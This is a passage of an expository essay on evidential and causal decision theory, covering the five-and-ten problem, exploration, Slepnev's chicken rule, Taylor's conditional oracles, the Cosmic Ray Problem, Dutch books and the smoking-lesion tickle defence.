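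Pruss illustrates the difficulty by adding a one-cent bonus for being perfectly rational by nature. The agent is sure that it qualifies, so loading the coin seems to be worth $2.01. But an agent that loaded the coin wouldn't be perfectly rational, so loading also seems to be worth $2.00. One cent doesn't affect the choice. Pruss then suggests a $10 bonus for *not* being perfectly rational by nature. Leaving the coin fair is still worth $3, but loading it is now worth $2 or $12, depending on whether the agent still believes it is perfectly rational when it supposes that it loads the coin.

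Causal suppositions give the right answer for the $10 bill, but an evidential agent can't use them everywhere. Suppose an agent is certain it will one-box and is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full. If it evaluates taking both boxes with a causal supposition, it keeps that probability at 99%. Taking both boxes is then worth $991,000, compared with $990,000 for taking one, so the agent would switch. It would be reasoning like a causal agent, but only about the options it was sure it wouldn't take.

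### Trying every option

An agent that *explores* takes each option with at least some small probability ε. Suppose it starts out convinced that the $10 is worthless, but 1% of the time takes whichever bill it values less. It will eventually take the $10 and find out that it is worth $10. Exploration also stops the rich trader from keeping the estimate at 0, because each time the agent takes the $10, the market pays out on bets about that bill instead of cancelling them. The rich trader loses money, and traders with more accurate estimates gain. Eventually the market's estimate is right, and the agent takes the $10 except when it explores.

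The direct cost of exploring is that the agent still occasionally takes the worse option. If it explores 1% of the time, an agent that has learned what the bills are worth earns an average of $9.95 per choice instead of $10. It can reduce this loss by exploring less often over time, as long as the rate doesn't fall too quickly. If it explores on day *n* with probability 1/*n*, it never stops for good, and it can expect to explore about 7.5 times in the first 1,000 days, losing about $37. If the probability is 1/*n*² instead, the expected total number of explorations is below 2, so the agent will almost certainly stop exploring at some point, possibly while it still has a false belief.

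Other mistakes are much worse than taking a $5 bill. An agent that explored 1% of the time when choosing between a donut and a year of torture would choose the torture about once in every hundred choices. If an option is fatal, the agent can't use what it learns. Exploration is therefore reasonable for repeated, low-stakes choices but a poor method for dangerous ones.

An agent free to set its own rate of exploration would also have a reason to set it to zero. A commenter on Pruss's post supposes that the agent leaves the coin fair with probability *c* and loads it otherwise. Its expected winnings are 2 + *c* dollars, which is highest when *c* is 1. Loading the coin then has probability zero, but the commenter sees no problem with this, since the agent has already found the best policy. However, the calculation takes the odds for the loaded coin as given, so it doesn't help an agent that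 lacks them.

Exploration must also be unpredictable to the agent. Computers usually produce "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number. An agent that knows both can work out when it will explore, and on every other occasion the options it won't choose still have probability zero. Exploration has another problem when predictors or copies of the agent are involved, because the result of a random trial may differ from the result of a deliberate choice.

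### Doing what it proves it will not do

Agents that act on proofs can use a related rule that doesn't involve chance. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes this rule and credits the basic idea jointly to Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility given that its program follows that policy. Before comparing its options, Slepnev's agent checks whether its formal system can prove that it will *not* perform some act. If so, it performs that act immediately. Slepnev calls this playing chicken with the universe.

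In the five-and-ten problem, the rule works as follows, provided that the formal system proves only true statements:

1. Suppose the system could prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent would then take it, and the system would have proved something false. So there is no such proof, and for the same reason there is no proof that the agent doesn't take the $5.
2. The system can easily prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10".
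3. If it could also prove "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0", the two statements together would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. By step 1, it can't prove that.
4. The only value that the agent can find for the $10 is therefore $10, and the only value it can find for the $5 is $5. It takes the $10.

The rule limits what the agent can know about itself. The agent always takes the $10, but its formal system can't prove this. A proof would show that the agent doesn't take the $5, and the rule would then make it take the $5. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, complains that the agent seems to deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and adds that it is unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. The agent's suppositions about untaken acts can also be strange. Since the agent takes the $5 only if the system proves something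 false, supposing that it takes the $5 may amount to supposing that arithmetic is inconsistent.

Benson-Tilsen gives some evidence that the loss of self-knowledge is hard to avoid. He studies simple agents that go through the possible payoffs of each act in a known order and record the first payoff they can prove. If such an agent tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5. It makes the same mistake whenever the first payoff it tries for the $10 is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. It avoids this if it always tries the highest possible payoff first. If it then proved that it won't take the $10, it would record the highest payoff for the $10 and take that bill, so the search order has the same effect as Slepnev's rule. He proves that no other order guarantees the best choice whatever the payoffs are. The result covers only this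 class of agents, which know everything their formal system can prove.

No real program meets that assumption. An agent with a limited search might find a misleading proof about the $10 before it finds a proof that it won't take the $10. A commenter on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* asks whether there must always be a shorter proof that the agent won't take the $10. Someone who replied doubts it, since it might be easy to prove that two events are equivalent and hard to prove that either has probability zero.

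The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. An agent that performs an act whenever it gives that act a probability of exactly zero is like Askell's rebellious Bob. The probability is wrong if it is zero, because the agent then performs the act, and also if it is positive and the act is bad, because the agent then doesn't. Benson-Tilsen notes that in one framework for agents that reason about their own probabilities, the rule may do no more than make the probability infinitesimal.

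### Noise that shrinks to zero

One can ask what an agent would do if it had a tiny chance of error, and then let that chance shrink to zero, instead of making the agent explore. If the agent takes the $10 by mistake with probability ε, the probability that it ends up $10 richer, given that it takes the $10, is ε/ε, or 1. This is true for every positive ε, so the limit is also 1. The agent can use this limit as its conditional probability when ε is zero, without ever having to make the mistake.

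Game theorists use the same device to exclude implausible equilibria. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose two people each decide whether to sign a contract, and each gets $1 if both sign and nothing otherwise. Neither signing is a Nash equilibrium, since one signature alone is worth nothing. But if each has a small chance of signing by mistake, signing has a positive expected payoff and refusing has none. *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015), an account of a workshop, defines a *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium as a limit of equilibria of games in which every player plays every strategy with at least some small probability. In the contract example, only the equilibrium in which both sign meets this definition.

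The result may depend on which errors one imagines. Hájek shows this by replacing the equator with a narrow strip around it, finding the share of the strip that lies in the western hemisphere, and letting the strip shrink to the equator. The share is ½ if the strip has even width, but ⅔ if the strip stays twice as wide in the west as in the east, so the limit depends on which strips one chooses. In the five-and-ten problem, however, any errors give the same value, as long as the $10 bill is worth $10 however the agent comes to take it.

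### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor uses a noise limit in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* to design an evidential agent that has accurate beliefs about itself and always takes the $10. The design builds on the imaginary devices of *Reflective Oracles*. Taylor starts with a finite set of programs. Each always halts, outputs 0 or 1, and may use random numbers and consult the oracle. A question to a *conditional oracle* names four of the programs, m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and asks which of these is larger:

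P(m₁ outputs 1 | n₁ outputs 1) or P(m₂ outputs 1 | n₂ outputs 1)

The oracle answers 1 if the first is larger and 0 if the second is larger. If they are equal, it may give either answer.

Since programs output only 0 or 1, Taylor's version of the five-and-ten problem treats the $10 as a win and the $5 as a loss. The agent asks whether it is more likely to win given that it takes the $10 than given that it takes the $5. It takes the $10 if the answer is 1 and the $5 if the answer is 0.

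The programs act on the oracle's answers, but which answers are correct depends on what the programs do, so Taylor works with probability distributions over oracles. An oracle is in effect a complete list of answers, and a finite set of programs allows only finitely many lists. Let Q be a distribution over these lists. All the programs use the same list, drawn from Q, so Q determines how likely each program is to output 1. A second distribution, Q′, is *accurate about* Q if a list drawn from Q′ is certain to answer correctly every question about what the programs do under Q.

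One might simply look for a distribution that is accurate about itself, but this would let the bad outcome back in. To avoid dividing by zero, Taylor's test of accuracy compares two products:

P(m₁ and n₁) · P(n₂) and P(m₂ and n₂) · P(n₁)

Each letter stands for that program outputting 1. If P(n₁) is zero, both products are zero, so either answer passes the test. A distribution under which the agent always takes the $5 can therefore be accurate about itself. Its lists all give 0 as the answer to the agent's question, and the test doesn't count this as an error.

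Taylor excludes this distribution by allowing only limits of *fully mixed* distributions, which give every possible list a positive probability. Q *leads to* Q′ if a sequence of fully mixed distributions Q₁, Q₂, … approaches Q and a second sequence Q₁′, Q₂′, … approaches Q′, where each Qₙ′ is accurate about Qₙ. Q also leads to any average of distributions that it leads to in this way. Q is *reflective* if it leads to itself.

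Only the limit of the noisy distributions has to be accurate about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, the noisy distributions can't be, since each gives some probability to wrong answers.

Such a limit always exists. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends the argument that a continuous graph from one side of a square to the other must meet the diagonal. The theorem covers rules that assign a set of points to each point of a space that is closed, bounded and convex (it contains every average of its points). If each assigned set is nonempty and convex, and the rule is preserved under limits, then some point belongs to its own set. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* describes such a rule as a lot like a continuous function.

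Taylor's points are the distributions over lists, and the rule assigns to each distribution Q the set of distributions that Q leads to. This set has at least one member, because one can always write down correct answers about a fully mixed distribution, and any Q is a limit of fully mixed ones. The set is convex because Taylor included the averages, and the rule is preserved under limits because its definition uses limits. Together, these conditions guarantee that some Q leads to itself.

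The proof that the agent takes the $10 is then short:

1. A reflective Q is a limit, or an average of limits, of distributions Qᵢ′ that are each accurate about a fully mixed Qᵢ.
2. Under each Qᵢ, some lists make the agent take the $10 and others make it take the $5. Both acts have positive probability.
3. Both conditional probabilities therefore exist. The probability of winning is 1 given the $10 and 0 given the $5.
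4. Since Qᵢ′ is accurate about Qᵢ, it answers 1 to the agent's question with certainty.
5. This remains true of limits and averages, so under Q the agent takes the $10 with certainty.

The proof also shows why Taylor calls the belief in taking the $5 extremely unstable. Even if the agent's probability of taking the $10 is only one in a billion, the only correct answer to its question is 1, and an agent that gets this answer always takes the $10. The forecast of 0.8 in Heitzig's startup example is less unstable, because repeated corrections move the forecast away from 0.8 gradually. Taylor's construction removes only the extreme cases. It keeps an equilibrium if there are near-equilibria with noise arbitrarily close to it, which makes it similar to trembling-hand perfection. Some of the equilibria it keeps may still be unstable in the ordinary sense.

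The agent loses nothing to exploration and can know exactly what it will do. But it relies on an oracle that is right about every act that has positive probability, however small. A betting market gives no such guarantee, so the construction doesn't deal with the rich trader. Taylor leaves open how to combine it with logical inductors and whether it works for infinitely many programs. There has been some progress towards computation with ordinary reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* uses them to build beliefs that are *limit-computable*, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that settles on the right answer, though there may be no way to tell when it has settled.

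### More options and more agents

A conditional oracle gives only two answers, so Taylor handles three options by splitting the agent into two parts. Suppose the options are $5, $10 and $15, and their chances of winning are 0, ½ and 1. The first part either takes the $5 or passes the choice to the second part, which takes the $10 or the $15. Taylor at first thought the noise would make both parts choose well, but then found a bad equilibrium in which the first part passes and the second always takes the $10.

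The fault lies in how the errors can be correlated. Let δ be a small number, and suppose the noisy distributions give these probabilities:

| First part | Second part's answer | Probability | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | $10 | 1 − δ − 2δ² | ½ |
| Takes $5 | $15 | δ | 0 |
| Passes | $15 | δ² | 1 |
| Takes $5 | $10 | δ² | 0 |

When the second part answers "$15", the first part has nearly always taken the $5 already. With δ at 0.01, the chance of winning is about 1% given "$15" and about 50% given "$10". The oracle therefore correctly favours the $10, and the comparison gets more lopsided as δ shrinks. In the limit, the first part never takes the $5, yet the prospect of its doing so keeps the second part from taking the $15. Taylor describes this as an irrational threat that matters even though it has probability zero. Questions with more than two answers could fix the problem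 for the choice among three bills, but Taylor considers it serious for sequences of decisions and for groups of agents with a common goal.

The choice of noise also matters in games between several agents. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the workshop report considers a distribution in which both prisoners stay silent with probability 1 − ε and both confess with probability ε. Under the prison terms in the textbook chapter, each prisoner expects one year given silence and five given confession, so silence is better, and in the limit as ε goes to zero, both are certain to stay silent. But if both usually confess and their errors are independent, each expects about eight years given silence and five given confession, and in the limit both are certain to confess. A commenter on the report showed that its definition of an equilibrium reduces to a much simpler condition, and a reply conceded that the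 definition was probably wrong.

Under Taylor's stricter definition, mutual silence and mutual confession are both still possible for two agents that consult the same conditional oracle. A distribution that gives every combination of acts a positive probability is an equilibrium exactly when each agent expects the same payoff from all its acts. For example, the prisoners might both confess with probability 9/12, and each of the other three combinations might have probability 1/12. A prisoner who stays silent then has an even chance of serving one year or eight, and one who confesses has a 10% chance of going free and otherwise serves five. The expected sentence is 4.5 years in both cases. Equilibria in which some combinations have probability zero are harder to characterise, because they depend on whether suitable noisy distributions approach them.

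Philosophers have a similar concept that doesn't involve oracles, called a *dependency equilibrium*. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* explains that each player in such an equilibrium maximises expected utility conditional on their own choice, and the players may regard their choices as correlated. This applies EDT to every player at once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two evidential agents that are certain of staying silent would each need a value for confessing, which depends on whether they think they would slip together or alone.

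## What does an agent infer from an act it was almost sure it would not perform?

Defenders of EDT often answer the problem of undefined values by supposing that an agent always has some chance of slipping. None of its options then has probability zero, so EDT can give each one a value. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a slip then becomes the most likely explanation of an unexpected act. If an agent is almost sure it will leave a $100 bill on the table, it may infer that something would have to go wrong for it to pick the bill up.

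### The Cosmic Ray Problem

In one example, an agent can take $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a vanishingly small probability of making it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

An evidential agent can choose the $1 over the $100 even though a ray is equally likely whichever bill it goes for. Suppose it believes that it almost always takes the $1. If it ever takes the $100, a ray is probably the reason, so it expects that taking the $100 would mean gaining $100 and paying $1,000. It therefore takes the $1, which makes its belief about itself true. Its belief about the $100 is also true, because it takes that bill only when a ray has struck, and it then ends up $900 poorer.

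The result depends on how sure the agent is. Let ε be the probability of a ray and d the agent's credence that its decision process will settle on the $100. Assume that rays strike independently of what the agent decides, and that it always finds out about them. The agent can end up with the $100 by settling on it and escaping a ray, which has probability d(1 − ε), or by settling on the $1 and being unlucky, which has probability (1 − d)ε. So

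P(ray | takes $100) = (1 − d)ε / [(1 − d)ε + d(1 − ε)]

V($100) = 100 − 1,000 × P(ray | takes $100)

If d equals ε, the two routes are equally likely. The chance of a ray given that the agent takes the $100 is then one half, so taking the $100 is worth −$400. When d is small, taking the $1 is worth almost exactly $1, because the agent expected to take it and doing so gives it almost no reason to suspect a ray. Taking the $100 is worth more only if the chance of a ray given that act is below 0.099, which requires d to be more than about 9.1ε. The table uses a ray probability of one in a million.

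| Credence that it settles on the $100 | P(ray given $100) | Value of taking the $100 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −$900 | $1 |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | −$400 | $1 |
| 5 in a million | 0.17 | −$67 | $1 |
| 9.1 in a million | 0.099 | $1 | Either |
| 20 in a million | 0.048 | $52 | $100 |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.001 | $99 | $100 |

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that in the five-and-ten problem without errors, any positive probability of taking the $10 makes the agent's estimates perfect. Here, an agent can have a positive credence in the better act, estimate every conditional probability correctly, and still take the worse bill. Letting the noise shrink to zero doesn't help either if the agent conditions on the bill its hand picks up, because once the noise falls below 9.1ε, the correct estimates favour the $1.

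To avoid the trap, the agent needs a credence of at least roughly ε(C − G)/G that it will settle on the better option, where C is the cost of an error and G is how much more the better option is worth than the other. A check-up costing less than $99 would create no trap, because even an agent certain that a ray had struck would do better by taking the $100. A check-up costing a million dollars would raise the threshold from about nine in a million to about 1%.

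An agent can also get stuck at lower confidence if errors are more frequent. With a one-in-a-million ray, it has to be more than 99.999% sure of the $1 to get stuck, and few agents have grounds for such confidence. But if something reversed one choice in a hundred and still cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to about 92%. An agent 95% sure of taking the $1 would then take it.

### Evaluating the decision instead of the movement

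The agent could evaluate what it decides instead of what its hand does. If it decides on the $100, it gets $100 unless a ray strikes, in which case it gets $1 and pays for the check-up. Deciding on the $1 works the other way round:

V(decides on $100) = 100(1 − ε) + (1 − 1,000)ε = 100 − 1,099ε

V(decides on $1) = 1(1 − ε) + (100 − 1,000)ε = 1 − 901ε

If the ray has a one-in-a-million chance of striking, these come to about $99.999 and $0.999. Deciding on the $100 is better whenever ε is below one half, whatever the value of d. The agent still follows EDT, since it ranks options by their news value, but its options are now decisions rather than acts.

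The two ways of describing an option are equivalent if nothing except the decision influences the act. In a forum post arguing that CDT and EDT should agree, abramdemski (2018) explicitly assumes this condition, called implementability, and admits it was the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept. A cosmic ray violates the assumption by giving the act a second cause.

A ray might also strike earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine it hitting the agent's brain, and this could happen while the agent is still choosing between the bills. The ray could then make the agent decide to take the $100, and the decision would be evidence of a ray, just as the movement was.

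To get around this, the agent could condition on a mathematical fact, such as "my program, given this input, outputs $100". A ray can change what a computer does, but not what its program would output if the computer ran it correctly. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, selects the output of the agent's decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome. They mention an evidential version that would condition on that output, but say that nobody has a formal definition of conditional probability that works for false logical statements. If the program in fact outputs "$1" and the agent can work this out, the statement it wants to condition on has probability zero. A person also has no source code to consult.

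Some explanations of an unexpected act also involve a reason for the agent to decide on it. In the earlier example of the $1 and $100 bills, an agent sure of taking the $100 thinks that it would take the $1 only if someone nearby were buying $1 bills for $1,000. Conditioning on a decision to take the $1 does not rule out this buyer. The $1 therefore looks better than the $100, so the agent takes the $1, contrary to what it was sure it would do. When the most likely explanation is a harmful error, the agent avoids the act and remains confident that it will not perform it.

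### Is the agent right to avoid the $100?

An evidential agent could accept the figures in the table and still defend taking the $1. If it is almost sure that it will take the $1, then learning that it had taken the $100 really would be bad news.

Commenters on the forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT* use bets to examine this defence. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The post argues that a causal agent is open to one whenever its estimate of what an act would cause differs from its estimate conditional on the act. In Death in Damascus, for example, while deciding, a causal agent that picks each city half the time thinks it has an even chance of survival, so it pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it lives. Once it has acted, it expects to die and sells the bet back for 0.5.

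A commenter called Diffractor objected with a version of the cosmic ray case. An agent can go left, which is worth 0, or right, which is worth −10, and being hit by a ray is worth −1,000. The causal estimate for going right is about −10. The conditional estimate is about −1,010, because the agent would go right only if a ray made it. A bookmaker might try to exploit the difference by offering a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without a ray. But the bet makes going right worth +1, so the agent now has an ordinary reason to go right, and doing so is no longer a sign of a ray.

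The post's answer was to use bets too small to change the choice. Suppose a ray has a probability of one in a million, and the agent deliberately tries going right only once in a billion choices. If it goes right, the chance that there was a ray is about 99.9%.

1. Before the decision, the agent can agree to lose 0.01 if it goes right, in return for 0.02 if it goes right and a ray has struck. Causal and evidential agents both accept.
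2. During the decision, the agent can gain 0.001 for going right if it agrees to lose 0.02 should a ray have struck. The causal agent now treats a ray as a one-in-a-million event, so it accepts.
3. If the agent goes right, it has lost 0.009 overall, whether or not there was a ray.

An evidential agent refuses the second bet. But the causal agent loses only if it goes right, and the author wanted a guaranteed loss. In a revised version, the causal agent first pays a millionth of a unit for a bet that returns 2 units if it goes right and a ray strikes. During the decision, it accepts a tenth of a millionth to give up the bet, so it loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens. An evidential agent seems to lose in this version too, because supposing that it goes left rules out going right, whether the agent supposes this causally or by conditioning. Either kind of agent would then sell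 the bet back for almost nothing.

The exchange supports the evidential agent's forecast, since before deciding, even the causal agent will bet that a ray is to blame if the agent goes right. It gives much weaker support to using that forecast to choose. The post itself notes that the amount a bookmaker can extract shrinks in proportion to the probability of the act, so an agent can keep a causal estimate for something it almost never does and lose very little money.

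Rays strike just as often whether the agent settles on the $1 or the $100, so avoiding the $100 costs it about $99 and prevents no check-ups. In Newcomb's problem, comparing people's winnings favours EDT, because those who take one box usually leave richer. Here, an evidential agent that evaluates its movements does badly by the same comparison, although one that evaluates its decisions does well.

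Yudkowsky and Soares trace the mistake to how EDT makes suppositions. When an evidential agent supposes that it takes the $100, it keeps every correlation between that act and the rest of the world, even those that no mechanism would preserve if the agent chose differently. A causal agent warned that it takes the $100 only when rays strike would take the $100 anyway and prove the warning false.

### Could a rational agent start with this belief?

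An agent takes the $1 only if it is already extremely confident that it will. If it gives each decision a credence of one half, the probability of a ray given that it takes the $100 is just ε, so it takes the $100.

Knowing that it follows EDT would neither give the agent this confidence nor rule it out. If the agent is certain that it will settle on the $1, EDT recommends the $1. If it is certain that it will settle on the $100, taking the $1 is worth −$999, and EDT recommends the $100. Either belief comes true, even if the agent is slightly less than certain. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the formula for EDT takes the agent's probabilities as given. It includes no method for constructing a consistent set of starting probabilities when some of them concern the agent's own acts.

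One commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* blames those starting probabilities, calling the credences in the left-or-right case "epistemically unsound". The commenter understands the case as one where the agent is very confident of going left and then goes right, and thinks the fault lies in the agent's model of the world, not in EDT. The commenter also concedes that EDT makes the modelling circular, since the model has to predict a choice that depends on the model. This objection is incomplete when applied to the $1 and $100 bills, because an agent confident of taking the $1 does take it. Anyone defending the objection there needs a reason other than inaccuracy to reject the agent's belief.

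Yudkowsky and Soares accept a complaint of this kind about a different example, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. They say that if everyone in the population follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and the agent's model is false. The Cosmic Ray Problem, however, can arise even if the agent's model is accurate.

One possible standard comes from Spohn's view that a deliberating agent has no credences about its choice. Such an agent has no value for d, so it can't calculate how likely a ray is given that it takes the $100. It can still calculate how likely a ray is given that it *decides* on the $100, and by using that probability it chooses the better bill. This standard helps only those who accept Spohn's view.

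Another forum post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, gives a reason to take the problem less seriously. It discusses a family of cases in which a troll may destroy a bridge as an agent crosses. According to the post, it is understandable for an agent to refuse to cross only because of its starting beliefs, and arguments that stop an agent from crossing whatever it believed at the start are more troubling. By that standard the Cosmic Ray Problem is mild, since almost any starting credence leads to the $100. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be satisfied, because they object to EDT making the agent's choice depend on its starting beliefs. A causal agent takes the $100 for every value of d.

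### Little evidence about rare acts

So far the agent has known the probability of a ray and calculated everything else exactly. An agent that has to learn what its acts lead to also faces a statistical problem, because it has few examples of acts it rarely performs.

Suppose an agent learns from its own record. It has decided to take the $100 in 20 of every million past choices, and rays have made it take the $100 in one more. Taking the $100 has earned it $52 on average, but each result is either $100 or −$900, with a standard deviation of about $213. The agent needs about 73 examples to estimate the average with a standard error of $25, and collecting them would take around 3.5 million choices. After 50,000 choices, it would probably have one example or none. If its only example came from a ray, it would estimate that taking the $100 earns −$900.

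*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proposes a way to limit the damage from such estimates. The agent has several hypotheses about how its acts affect its payoff, and tests them against conditional estimates from a betting market. Any disagreement between a hypothesis and the market is multiplied by the probability that the agent will use that hypothesis. A wild estimate about an act the agent almost never performs then has almost no effect, and the agent relies on the hypothesis's own prediction. This prevents a poor estimate from eliminating a good hypothesis, but the hypothesis the agent relies on may still be wrong. A comment below the post reports no known example in which the method outperforms simply using the market's estimates.

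More data doesn't always help. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a version of the bridge case in which the troll destroys the bridge only when the agent crosses as an experiment. If an agent that learns from trial and reward starts out thinking that crossing is good, it crosses on purpose, and the result confirms its opinion. If it starts out thinking that crossing is bad, it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge collapses each time. Its estimate of what happens when it crosses gets more accurate with every attempt, and that estimate keeps it from crossing deliberately, just as the rays kept the agent from choosing the $100.

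Exploration works better against cosmic rays if the agent explores often enough. Suppose it deliberately takes the $100 in 1% of its choices, and a ray makes it do so in one choice in a million. It will then have about 10,000 deliberate examples for each one caused by a ray, and it will value the $100 at about $99.90. If it deliberately took the $100 only once in a billion choices, the rate in the bets on going left or right, rays would still cause nearly every example, however long the agent kept its record.

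## Does watching its own deliberation change what an evidential agent chooses?

A cosmic ray can reverse a choice without warning, but many other hidden causes work through the agent's motives. An agent that notices those motives may already have the information its act would provide. Defenders of EDT rely on this in the *smoking lesion* problem, where a lesion, like Fisher's gene, causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless.

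Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, calls this a standard example of confounding, where two things are correlated because they share a cause. In Jeffrey's example, a smoker's probability of cancer is 0.093 if they continue and 0.025 if they quit. Suppose smoking is worth 5 to them and cancer is worth −100. Continuing is worth 5 − 9.3 = −4.3 and quitting is worth −2.5, so EDT seems to recommend quitting, although quitting does not prevent cancer.

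People disagree much less about the smoking case than about Newcomb's problem. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) reports knowing of nobody who thinks the smoker should quit. Defenders of EDT therefore usually try to show that their theory permits smoking.

### The tickle defence

Suppose the lesion works by producing a craving, or "tickle". A smoker who feels the craving can conclude that they have the lesion. Their probability of cancer is 0.2 whether they smoke or not, so continuing is worth 5 − 20 = −15 and quitting is worth −20. A smoker who feels no craving can conclude that the lesion is absent. Their probability of cancer is 0.01 either way, so continuing is worth 4 and quitting is worth −1. Smoking is better by 5 in both cases, so EDT agrees with CDT.

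Some hidden causes produce no feeling. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent can always use a proposition describing its own beliefs and desires just as well. Others called this proposition a *metatickle*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, quotes the argument's assumptions. The agent must know what it believes and wants, and how strongly. The common cause must influence the act only through those beliefs and desires, which then lead a rational agent to judge the act best. The agent must also believe that the cause works this way.

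Khan (2023) sets out the reasoning in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the outcome that C also influences, and T the full description of the agent's beliefs and desires.

1. The cause affects the act only through T, so once T is given, the cause makes no further difference: P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. The agent knows T, so by its own credences P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
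3. If the cause is no evidence about the act, the act is no evidence about the cause: P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. The act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C. So P(S | A) = P(S).

EDT now uses the same probabilities as CDT. The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem. The predictor must have forecast the agent's choice from something about its mind. If the agent knows what that was, its choice is no further evidence about the opaque box, so it should take both boxes. Evidentialists who want to permit smoking but take one box therefore need a reason why the defence works for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem.

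Step 3 also requires the agent to be uncertain what it will do. If the agent knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule, and can work out what they imply, then P(A | T) is 0 or 1, and one of the two probabilities in step 3 is undefined. So the agent must know enough about itself to screen off the cause, but not enough to be certain of its choice.

Self-knowledge doesn't help an evidential agent when the correlation between her choice and the outcome doesn't come from her motives. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who predicts people accurately and writes to a woman called Eve only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that her house has no termites. Termites would cost her far more than the blackmailer wants, so as an evidential agent she pays. She pays even if she knows her own motives perfectly,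 because the correlation comes from the blackmailer's rule for sending letters.

### Causes that bypass beliefs and desires

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. He objected that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Something other than their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are.

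Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since a causal agent must weigh every relevant hypothesis about causes, and that it is fair to compare the best version of each theory. This answers someone who is comparing the theories, but it doesn't help a smoker who can't tell whether their craving is the kind that the lesion produces.

Neal describes a lesion that causes cancer and makes people more likely to use a decision rule like CDT, which recommends smoking, but leaves their beliefs and desires unchanged. Everyone wants to smoke, though they want to avoid cancer much more. Everyone also knows that smoking and cancer are correlated, and that a randomized trial found no effect of smoking on cancer. Interviews with smokers and non-smokers find no difference in what they believe or want. Because there is no craving to notice beforehand, deciding to smoke is itself evidence of the lesion,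 and EDT seems to recommend abstaining.

Eells had dismissed such cases because he thought a common cause can't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal answers that whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, careful people on the other side have been wrong about decision theory for decades. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had dismissed such cases because a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT give those people the same advice, but everyone in Neal's story has heard of the correlation.

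Neal thinks one should still smoke. If someone noticed that people who decide rationally get cancer more often than people who don't, it would be odd to try to avoid cancer by deciding irrationally.

An agent that knows which rule it follows has another reply, because it can apply Eells's argument to the rule as well. If it is sure that it follows EDT, it already has good evidence that it lacks the lesion, and smoking would not remove that evidence. Neal's case is therefore a problem for agents that learn their decision rule only by seeing what they do.

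### Deliberation in small steps

Eells's argument starts with an agent that already knows its own mind. Skyrms asked what would happen if the agent had to learn about itself by deliberating. In his model, it repeats a loop:

1. It works out the news value of each option from its current credences.
2. It becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the option with the higher value.
3. It revises its other credences in light of this, and starts again.

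The third step decides whether the tickle defence succeeds. Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 90% accurate. One-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so the agent becomes more confident that it will one-box. If it updates by Jeffrey conditioning, the probabilities of the $1,000,000 being there given one-boxing and two-boxing stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Every later round therefore gives the same two values, and the agent approaches certainty that it will one-box. It has learned what it will probably do but nothing about why, so it hasn't acquired a metatickle.

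Skyrms therefore also considered an agent that learns about its motives as it makes up its mind. The gap between the two conditional probabilities is widest when the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as the agent approaches certainty about which option it will choose. Eells and Jeffrey had both described an agent at the end of deliberation as nearly certain of its act, so this seemed a fair way to represent their idea.

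The agent still doesn't always end up taking both boxes. For example, suppose the gap is 3.2 × x(1 − x), where x is the agent's credence in two-boxing, so the gap is 0.8 when the agent is undecided. One-boxing looks better as long as the gap is above 0.001, so an undecided agent moves towards one-boxing until it is about 99.97% sure of it. At that point the gap is 0.001 and the options are equally good. Any change in the agent's confidence would then reverse itself, because two-boxing would look better if it became surer of one-boxing, and one-boxing would look better if it became less sure. The agent therefore stays there, in Skyrms's words "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only an agent that started out more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing would become certain of it.

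Eells replied in 1984 that an agent may feel some urgency to decide, and will then avoid getting stuck. Huttegger objects that EDT evaluates acts by credences and utilities, and that a preference for deciding quickly is not a credence or a utility. Adding such a preference produces a new theory. It is also unclear why an agent in a hurry would settle on taking two boxes when it is 99.97% sure it will take one.

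### Letting the correlation fade

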